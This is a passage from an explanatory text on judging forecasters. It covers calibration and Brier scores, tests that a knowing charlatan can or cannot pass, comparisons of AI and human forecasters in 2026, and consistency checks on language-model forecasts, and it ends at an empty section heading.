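Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower figure is better, despite the name. Dora and Emil are both perfectly calibrated and score zero, because it rained on exactly the share of days that each of them stated. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Dora's forecasts don't separate them at all, while Emil's divide the days into a group that is 90 per cent wet and a group that is 10 per cent wet.

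Fay's score is almost as good as Emil's, even though she was certain every day and wrong on ten days. Wang and colleagues point out that AI systems can also score well while being overconfident. They report calibration separately because anyone who weighs a probability against costs, such as a farmer deciding whether to pay for covers, needs the probability itself to be right.

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. In a desert where it rains on 5 days in 100, someone who forecasts a 5 per cent chance of rain every day scores 0.0475, about half Emil's score, without knowing which days will be wet. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

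### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test for weather forecasters and proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass it in the long run. Dora also passes, but she at least had to know that half the days would be wet. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass, whatever the weather does, if he chooses his forecasts partly at random.

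The forecaster needs to pick his number at random because an opponent who controlled the weather could otherwise predict each forecast and make it wrong. She could make it rain whenever he was going to put the chance of rain below 50 per cent, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points, and he would fail badly. If he uses a random device, she can't know which number he will announce.

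In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster uses only the numbers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and records how often it rained after each. If the record for some number is exactly right so far, he announces that number. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring numbers, say 40 and 50, such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. It can't rain too seldom after a forecast of 0 or too often after a forecast of 100, so the error must change direction somewhere in between.

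He now chooses at random between 40 and 50. Rain would make the record for 40 worse and the record for 50 better, and a dry day would do the opposite. If he favours the number with the smaller accumulated error, in the right proportion, the expected worsening and the expected improvement nearly cancel whether or not it rains. The remainder depends on the gap between the two numbers. Over a long period his forecasts are therefore calibrated to within roughly that gap, and he can narrow the gap by using more numbers.

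A shorter proof, by the game theorist Sergiu Hart, treats forecasting as a game against the weather. A forecaster who knew how the weather would be generated could pass by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax theorem then guarantees that one random method of forecasting passes against every possible sequence of weather. The proof relies on a true expert always passing, so the property that makes the test fair to experts also allows people who know nothing about the weather to pass.

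*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) calls a test *manipulable* if a forecaster who knows nothing can choose theories at random and be nearly certain of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes. Many standard tests use only the forecasts someone actually made and the outcomes that followed, and several researchers have shown that such tests are manipulable if they reliably pass true experts. An examiner could instead require a Brier score of, say, 0.1 or lower, but she would then fail true experts whenever events are hard to predict. On tosses of a fair coin, for example, nobody can expect to do better than 0.25.

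Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that a true expert passes with probability one and a charlatan cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster must submit in advance a complete theory that gives the probability of each outcome after every possible history, including histories that will never happen. The tester has an infinite list of outcome sequences, chosen so that any finite run of outcomes is the start of one of them. Around each listed sequence she marks a region, made up of the sequences that match it for long enough that the theory gives the region very little probability. She repeats this with ever smaller regions, and rejects the theory if the actual sequence of outcomes falls inside a marked region every time and is not itself on the list.

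Whatever random method a charlatan uses, he is certain to fail on a set of sequences that is "large" in the topological sense. But a set can be large in this sense and still be very improbable. For example, if the theory is that a fair coin decides every outcome, the tester rejects it on a topologically large set of sequences that has probability zero under that theory. Olszewski and Sandroni also report that every test has a related weakness. If the examiner can list a finite number of ways in which the outcomes might be generated, a charlatan can make himself very unlikely to fail under any of them. The test is important in theory but would give an examiner little protection in practice.

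### Rewards, rivals and what a good record shows

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, redefine an expert as someone who can learn about the probabilities but need not know them at the start. They show that a contract can then separate some charlatans from experts. Suppose one of two possible outcomes has a 75 per cent chance, but nobody knows which. The forecaster receives $360, names the outcome he thinks less likely, and pays $800 if it happens. For $20, an expert can run a pilot study that points to the more likely outcome three times in four.

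An expert who starts out undecided reduces his chance of paying the penalty from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent by running the study. After the cost of the study and an expected penalty of $300, he expects to gain $40. A charlatan who is equally undecided can't run the study, so he expects to lose $40 and should refuse the contract. But a charlatan who is wrongly sure of himself thinks he has only a 25 per cent chance of paying the penalty, so he accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert will put off every charlatan.

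Their definition fits some evidence from real tournaments. They cite a 2020 study in which forecasters who revised their predictions more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. The accuracy of their first forecasts, however, was unrelated to how often they revised.

An examiner can also compare forecasters with one another. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test, in which the examiner groups days by the combination of everyone's forecasts rather than by one person's. On the days when Dora said 50 per cent and Emil said 90, it rained 90 per cent of the time, and on the days when she said 50 and he said 10, it rained 10 per cent of the time. Emil's forecasts are still right in both groups, but Dora's are wrong in both, so she fails this test even though she passed when tested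 alone.

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test with probability one, whatever the others do. If such a person is among those tested, a charlatan can pass only in a set of worlds that is small in the topological sense, and this guarantee has the same weakness as before. If none of the forecasters knows anything, the comparison may not expose any of them. For example, Dora would still look perfect beside someone who also says 50 per cent every day.

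Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what happened. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always says 60 per cent and another always says 10. After one wet day and one dry day, the 60 per cent forecaster has given the outcomes a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the other has given them 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After ten wet and ten dry days, the ratio between them is about 18,000 to 1. It would be right to prefer the 60 per cent forecaster, but that forecast is still wrong every day, because the true chance of rain is 50 per cent. The test can show which forecaster was closer to the truth, but even the better one may be far from it.

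An examiner should therefore give little credit to calibration alone. A low Brier score on questions someone else chose is better evidence, if other forecasters answered the same questions and did worse. She should also ask how many people competed. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so he may well be skilled, but the best few records among very many customers will include a lot of luck.

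### Where AI forecasters stood in 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same events, such as the price of oil or the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to the Hindustan Times, there were hundreds of entrants, and AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system in Texas, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

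The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, so luck matters a great deal. Liang's system was also leading a separate contest for AI systems, which makes it less likely that he just got lucky. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches, even though Preseen's system had come third in the spring Cup.

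From January to May 2026, Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, made a stricter comparison. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another, and hid the professionals' answers from the AI systems. On 99 shared questions, the AI team's average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. In the previous tournament, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03 on 93 questions (interval −28.63 to −11.41).

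The gap between the professionals and the AI team had clearly shrunk, but 99 questions are too few to show whether it had closed. Metaculus would need about four times as many questions to halve the width of the interval. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, though the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every AI system.

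*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, makes the best-known claim that AI systems equal superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of AI systems, has "dataset" questions, generated from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute tested whether superforecasters were more accurate than the leading systems, and could not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

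A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour would appear by chance about one time in seven. This is weak evidence of a difference, and it doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. The comparison also relies on a statistical estimate, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the systems are answering newer questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

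In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that models would catch up in late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If its July finding holds, they caught up slightly early but well inside the interval.

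Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well on market questions by copying the market prices. The institute had found that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

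Copying a good forecast, such as a market price, is a sensible way to score well, but the score then does not show how well the forecaster would do on a question that no market covers. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), written under a pseudonym, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by 11 August 2026, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Without that allowance, about 26 of 527 forecasters would appear to beat the market at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if all of them were exactly as accurate as the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their parity on these questions may mean only that both stay near the market price.

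Wang and colleagues tested AI systems without giving them market prices. They posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. The models could search only material published before that date, and known prediction-market sites were blocked. On the 54 questions that a market also covered, the leading systems matched the market, and the best three scored slightly better. This is evidence that the systems can do more than copy market prices, though 54 questions is a small sample and some news articles may have mentioned market odds.

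The results on all 287 questions were less impressive. Even the best system's squared error was only about 31 per cent lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50 per cent, and on about a quarter of the questions the systems did worse on average than that forecaster. Wang and colleagues also admit that some questions were written by people or systems that could already see the outcomes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, many papers claiming that language models beat superforecasters also used past events, and many of them report that information about the outcomes may have leaked.

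### Using checkable forecasts to judge uncheckable ones

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that uses seed questions to decide which experts to trust on questions nobody can yet answer. Resources (2016) describes how it works. Around ten experts estimate uncertain quantities, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. They also estimate about ten quantities from their own field as seed questions. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below.

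These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert is calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values will fall in her lowest range, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest. Her *statistical accuracy* is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert's results would differ from these shares by at least as much as hers do. Her *informativeness* is higher when her numbers are closer together. The basic formula for the weight she gets is:

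weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness

An expert whose accuracy falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. If five of the ten true values fall in each of Greta's two middle ranges, her accuracy is about 0.55. Hugo gives much narrower ranges, and four true values fall below them, four above, and one in each middle range. His accuracy is about 0.000005, so even if his informativeness is three times Greta's, he has almost no influence on the result. Because the two scores are multiplied, greater precision increases an expert's influence only if the expert is reasonably well calibrated.

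Cooke's supporters criticise the Brier score for mixing these two qualities into one number. They also test the weights by calculating them from some of the seed questions and applying them to the rest, which researchers have done for 62 studies. According to Resources, weighting experts by performance gives better results than weighting them equally. But this shows only that skill carries over from one seed question to another. An expert who estimates last year's ice loss well may understand very little about how an ice sheet would collapse, and the method cannot reveal this unless some seed questions require that knowledge.

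**Conditional and causal questions.** A government deciding on a policy wants to know what will happen if it adopts the policy and if it doesn't. It can do only one, so the forecast for the other can never be scored. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

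Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a government whether one event would cause another. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a forecaster may correctly predict that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. But a bad economy in 2026 could both turn voters against the Republicans and continue into 2027, in which case the Democrats' victory would not be the cause. An AI system could try to separate correlation from causation by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations. This works only if the variables include the important common causes. At least one company is trying something similar, but there is no published test of how well it works.

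Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations, because they can return to a saved game and play it again. By replaying it many times, they can count how often an event happens, which gives them ground truth for its probability. They couldn't do this with a real-world event, which either happens or doesn't, so a single outcome can't show whether a 30 per cent forecast was right. They can also change only one thing in a saved game and observe the effect, which lets them see both branches of a conditional question.

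The results will carry over to real policies only if causal questions are harder than ordinary ones for AI systems by about the same amount in Freeciv and in the real world. Astral Codex Ten considers this plausible enough for the results to count as preliminary evidence. The assumption is much weaker than assuming that a model good at forecasting Freeciv is also good at forecasting economies, but nobody can fully check it in the real world because only one branch ever occurs there.

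**Longer horizons.** *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) also used Freeciv and found that short-range accuracy can be a misleading guide. The researchers stopped games between AI players partway through, described the state of the world in words, and asked language models to predict quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population at seven later times. Each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score for the question "will the value be below *z*?" over every possible value of *z*.

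They then compared accuracy with a general index of the models' capabilities. For the nearest date, more capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of +0.67. For the furthest date, more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42 across 28 models and a 95 per cent interval from −0.72 to −0.02. Merrill and colleagues traced this to quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. More capable models detected the growth and raised their highest estimates to follow it, so those estimates were far too high when the growth stopped.

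To check this explanation, they simulated 50 epidemics in which infections first grew exponentially and then fell after a public-health intervention. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62, but they did better (+0.61) when the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall. The pattern also appeared in real data on house prices, hyperinflation and COVID-19, although the researchers had selected those cases because the trends broke.

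The measles data avoid that problem. They include all 1,339 usable state-seasons in the United States from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, but −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. Someone who picked a model for its two-week record would therefore have tended to pick a worse one for twenty-week forecasts.

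The choice of score matters a great deal. More capable models did better (+0.45) on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, scored with the Brier score. If 500 people fall ill and a model gave a high chance that more than 1,000 would, its Brier score on that question can't be worse than 1, however many cases it expected. The continuous score keeps getting worse as the model's estimates rise from thousands to millions. That difference would matter to a hospital ordering beds, so a good Brier score would be poor evidence that the hospital should rely on the model.

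Telling models what the numbers represented sometimes removed the problem. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and the start date for the COVID-19 data, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Telling models what the data were made no difference for hyperinflation, although they nearly always recognised the crisis when asked. One model wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but still followed the trend and gave middle estimates roughly seven million times too high. The real-data tests limited how much the models could reason before answering, but in the Freeciv tests the pattern was stronger among models that reasoned at length.

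**Forecasts of the past.** Researchers can't wait fifty years to score a fifty-year forecast. They could instead train a language model only on text written before, say, 1930, ask it about 1950, and score its twenty-year forecast right away. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but people made those forecasts.

It would be difficult to keep later information out. Old books often have modern introductions, and a scanned page may carry the wrong date. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' automatic reviewer withheld 16 per cent of the 302,561 web pages it checked because they contained later information or had no clear date. Even if no later information got in, the test would have fewer independent results than questions. A hundred questions about 1950 might all depend on whether the model foresaw a second world war, so it could get most of them right or wrong together. Researchers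 could reduce this problem by training models with several different end dates, but those models would still have read far less than current ones.

Forecasts of AI progress show that a good record in one subject may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

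One explanation is that superforecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and then make small adjustments, which works badly when a field is changing quickly. Another is bad luck, since progress on different AI tasks tends to speed up or slow down together, so dozens of wrong forecasts may amount to one shared error about the overall pace. The company leaders' success is equally hard to interpret, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after 18 months of it, whether or not he can tell when it will slow down.

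## Forecasts that cannot yet be scored: checking whether answers fit together

Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until 2060, but an examiner can ask the forecaster several related questions today and check whether the answers could all be right. The man with the bathroom scale found a fault this way without knowing his weight, and computer scientists have turned this kind of check into a general method for testing AI systems.

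### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the method formally. Let x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> be questions, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n</sub> their unknown right answers, and f(x) the answer a system gives to question x. The examiner looks for a relation P between questions that forces a relation Q between their right answers:

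if P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>), then Q(y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n</sub>)

She then tests whether Q also holds for f(x<sub>1</sub>), …, f(x<sub>n</sub>). If it doesn't, at least one of the system's answers is wrong, but she can't tell which. For example, a football team can win the World Cup only if it survives the group stage. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage has therefore made a mistake, whatever Argentina goes on to do.

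The examiner has to know that the relation holds, but this is usually much easier than knowing the answers. In chess, such relations follow from the rules. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after that move.

Fluri and colleagues used such rules to test Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than people. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Turning or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of 200,000 random positions without pawns, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. Playing the only legal move changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 6.3 per cent of 400,000 positions from a database of games, and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01 per cent. In one master-level game, Leela estimated Black's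 chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, the estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

Leela plays very well despite these mistakes, so a failed check is good evidence against particular answers but weak evidence about a judge's overall skill. Passing is also weak evidence if the examiner picks questions at random. When the researchers used a search algorithm to look for positions that would produce contradictions, they found up to nine times as many large contradictions as they did by random sampling.

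In their forecasting test, the researchers gave two OpenAI models in use in 2023 1,220 versions of 380 questions. They counted how often each model broke a rule by a wide margin.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
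| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers questions such as what the men's 100-metre record will be in 2028, 2032 and 2036, since the record cannot get slower. Each rule has its own scale, so the rows can't be compared. For Bayes' rule, a gap of 0.04 between two products of probabilities counted as wide, while for negation the gap had to exceed 0.2. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the wide gaps on reworded questions.

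The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Its failures on negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its forecasts did not become more coherent in general. Failures on rewording rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and failures on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent.

In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects. Courts can't fully check such decisions against outcomes, since nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues therefore invented ten variants of each suspect, with better or worse criminal records and everything else unchanged. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. The figure may be low only because the model applied a simple rule to a few facts about each suspect,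 much as Carl consistently rated job applicants by height.

### What incoherent probabilities cost

Iris gives a probability of 0.7 that people will be living permanently on the Moon in 2060. Asked separately whether the Moon will have no permanent residents that year, she gives 0.5. If she treats her probabilities as fair prices for bets, she will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the Moon has permanent residents and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. The two tickets cost her $1.20, and exactly one of them will be worth $1, so she is certain to lose $0.20. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. If her two probabilities had added up to less than 1, she would have lost money by selling both tickets at her prices.

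Iris could protect her money by refusing to bet, but her probabilities would still be faulty. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a result that shows the fault without betting. Suppose she lowers both probabilities by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, and compares the squared errors.

| | Error on "residents" | Error on "no residents" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Moon has residents** | | | |
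| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| **The Moon has none** | | | |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The sum falls by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs, so Iris knows today that the new pair will score better. If each pair of probabilities is plotted as a point, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of the line are the two possible outcomes. The summed squared error is the squared distance from Iris's point to the end that represents the actual outcome. The point on the line nearest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), so Iris moves at right angles to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either end falls by the square of the distance she moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. De Finetti proved more generally that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has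 a lower summed squared error in every possible outcome, and that no set has a lower error than a coherent set in every outcome.

The guarantee covers only the summed error. If the Moon has residents, Iris's error on the first question rises from 0.09 to 0.16, so she would regret the change if she cared only about that question. The result also doesn't show that coherent forecasters are more accurate than incoherent ones. Someone who says 0.1 and 0.9 is coherent, but if the Moon has residents, his summed error will be 1.62, nearly five times Iris's original 0.34.

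### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether coherence and accuracy tend to go together, using questions whose outcomes were available to them but not to the models. They first needed a measure of incoherence that would work for every rule. The simplest is to add up how far the probabilities miss. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1. This measure scores 0.5 and 0.6 the same as 0.89 and 0.01, because both pairs miss by 0.1. But the second pair is a much bigger mistake, because it gives the negation a 1 per cent chance when the other answer implies 11 per cent.

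Their *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a particular kind of market. A trader who moves the price of an event from *q* to *p* receives log(*p*/*q*) if it happens and log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it doesn't, and pays when the figure is negative. Against Iris, the best plan is to move 0.7 to about 0.604 and 0.5 to about 0.396. If the Moon has residents, the trader loses 0.147 on the first price and gains 0.190 on the second. If it has none, he gains 0.277 and loses 0.234. He makes about 0.043 in both cases. For an event and its negation with prices *a* and *b*, the guaranteed profit is:

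profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The profit is 0.010 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01, so the second pair counts as nearly six times as bad. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit reached 0.01. By this standard o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on questions from forecasting platforms.

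The researchers tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on two sets of questions that resolved in the summer of 2024, one from forecasting platforms and the other from news articles. In the table below, a positive correlation means that forecasters who broke the rule more badly also had worse Brier scores.

| Check | Requirement | Platform questions | News questions |
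|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no more probable than P or than Q, and at least P plus Q minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as probable as each, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
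| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the probabilities of Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, so their top results are less likely to be due to luck. The negation check gave opposite results on the two sets, so it would be unwise to rank forecasters by that check alone.

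The differences may arise because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50 per cent, as Dora did about the rain, passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the formulas in the table, she also passes "consequence", "and–or", "and" and "or". She fails only "but" and the two conditional checks, which were the three that best predicted accuracy on the news questions.

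The combined correlations are less impressive when compared with those for an ordinary exam. The models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Better models tend to do better on most tasks, including giving coherent forecasts. A second measure of incoherence, which compares the model with a forecaster who counts outcomes in simulated worlds, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

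These correlations come from questions that all resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues hope they also hold over longer periods, and have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. In Merrill, Lee and Karger's experiments, models that were better at short-range forecasts were sometimes worse at long-range ones, so a check that identifies good forecasters for next month might identify the wrong ones for 2060.

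### Repairing incoherent forecasts

Making incoherent forecasts coherent might remove some of their errors. Paleka and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, related questions and replacing its answers with the coherent prices that the trader would have chosen. The new forecasts broke the targeted rules less often, but they did no better on the other rules and were not reliably more accurate.

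Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use an election to illustrate the difficulty in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so these answers can't both be right. *Projection* moves them to the nearest coherent pair, which is 45 per cent for each. If the true probabilities are 50 and 40 per cent, projection improves both answers. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the summed squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, as de Finetti's result requires, but the answer about the one-point win, which was exactly right, becomes five percentage points too high.

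Projection uses only the numbers, so it can't show which answer is better. Yuan and colleagues therefore also used the reasons behind the numbers. They took questions from ForecastBench and had a language model write related questions for each. These included the question's opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The average group had about seven questions. The researchers checked 50 groups of each kind by hand and found no mistakes. By the formula for unbroken records, at most about 6 per cent of the groups of each kind were faulty, with 95 per cent confidence.

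GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with access to web search, then answered each question separately and gave its reasons. A smaller model, the reconciler, read all the questions, answers and reasons in a group and produced a new probability for each question. Yuan and colleagues had trained the reconciler on earlier questions to keep three quantities low, weighted about equally: the Brier score on the original questions, the violations of the logical rules, and the distance from GPT-5.1's first answers.

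They tested the reconciler on 1,587 questions published between 10 May and 5 July 2026 and compared it with other ways of revising the same forecasts. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of rules about sums | Violations of rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
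| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told to obey the rules, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasons | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Reconciler trained without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Reconciler trained with no penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Reconciler trained on ten runs of the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

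The reconciler reduced the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The two methods that removed every violation did much worse, and one made the forecasts less accurate. De Finetti's guarantee doesn't rule this out, even for projection, because it covers the total error over each group, while Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier score from the original questions alone.

The last four rows suggest where the extra accuracy came from. Without the reasons, the reconciler lost most of its advantage. It was about as accurate as before without the penalty for violations, and also when it saw ten answers to the same question and no related questions. Neither difference from the full method was statistically significant (p = 0.70 and p = 0.78). Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training on past outcomes and weighing the reasons, with little sign that coherence itself contributed. Yuan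 and colleagues claim only that no alternative they tried improved both coherence and accuracy as much, and their results support this.

The average of ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the reconciler either (p = 0.21). Some of the test questions differed only in their deadlines, but the significance tests treated them as independent, which probably made the p-values somewhat too low.

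### Why a coherent fiction passes every check

Passing all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks, and every other check that rests on logic and probability alone, shows only that some distribution of probability over possible futures would produce the forecaster's answers. A forecaster could take a novel set in 2060, give 99 per cent of his probability to the future it describes, and spread the other 1 per cent over different futures. If he worked out every answer from these probabilities by the rules of probability, he would pass all the checks. A second forecaster could do the same with a different novel, and the two would contradict each other on almost every question.

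Philosophers have long objected to *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, because beliefs can fit together and still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* divides this problem into two objections. The isolation objection is that how beliefs relate to one another can't show that they match the world. The alternative systems objection is that there are always other systems that are just as coherent but incompatible with this one. Most coherentists reply by giving special weight to beliefs that come from observation, so that coherent fiction no longer counts as much as a coherent record of what someone observed.

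Coherentists usually use "coherence" to mean that claims support one another, not just that they obey the rules of probability. For example, "John was at the crime scene", "John owns a gun of the type the robber used" and "John paid a large sum into his bank the next day" support one another because each is more probable if the others are true. Unrelated claims can be consistent without supporting one another. The debate about whether coherence is evidence of truth is mostly about this mutual support.

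The case for checking whether answers fit together rests on an argument about witnesses that the philosopher C. I. Lewis made in 1946. He argued that if several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because if their reports were false, they could have told any number of different stories. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that John is the robber, and each witness has a 60 per cent chance of naming him if he is and a 10 per cent chance if he isn't. If one witness names him, the probability that he is the robber rises to 40 per cent. If a second, independent witness also names him, it rises to 80 per cent.

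In the standard model, agreement between witnesses raises the probability only if each report is some evidence on its own. If each witness would name John equally often whether or not he did it, a thousand matching reports leave the probability at 10 per cent. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, claimed in 1985 that agreement counts even if each witness is worthless alone. The reports must also be independent. If the second witness only repeats what the first one told him, the probability stays at 40 per cent.

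### The impossibility results

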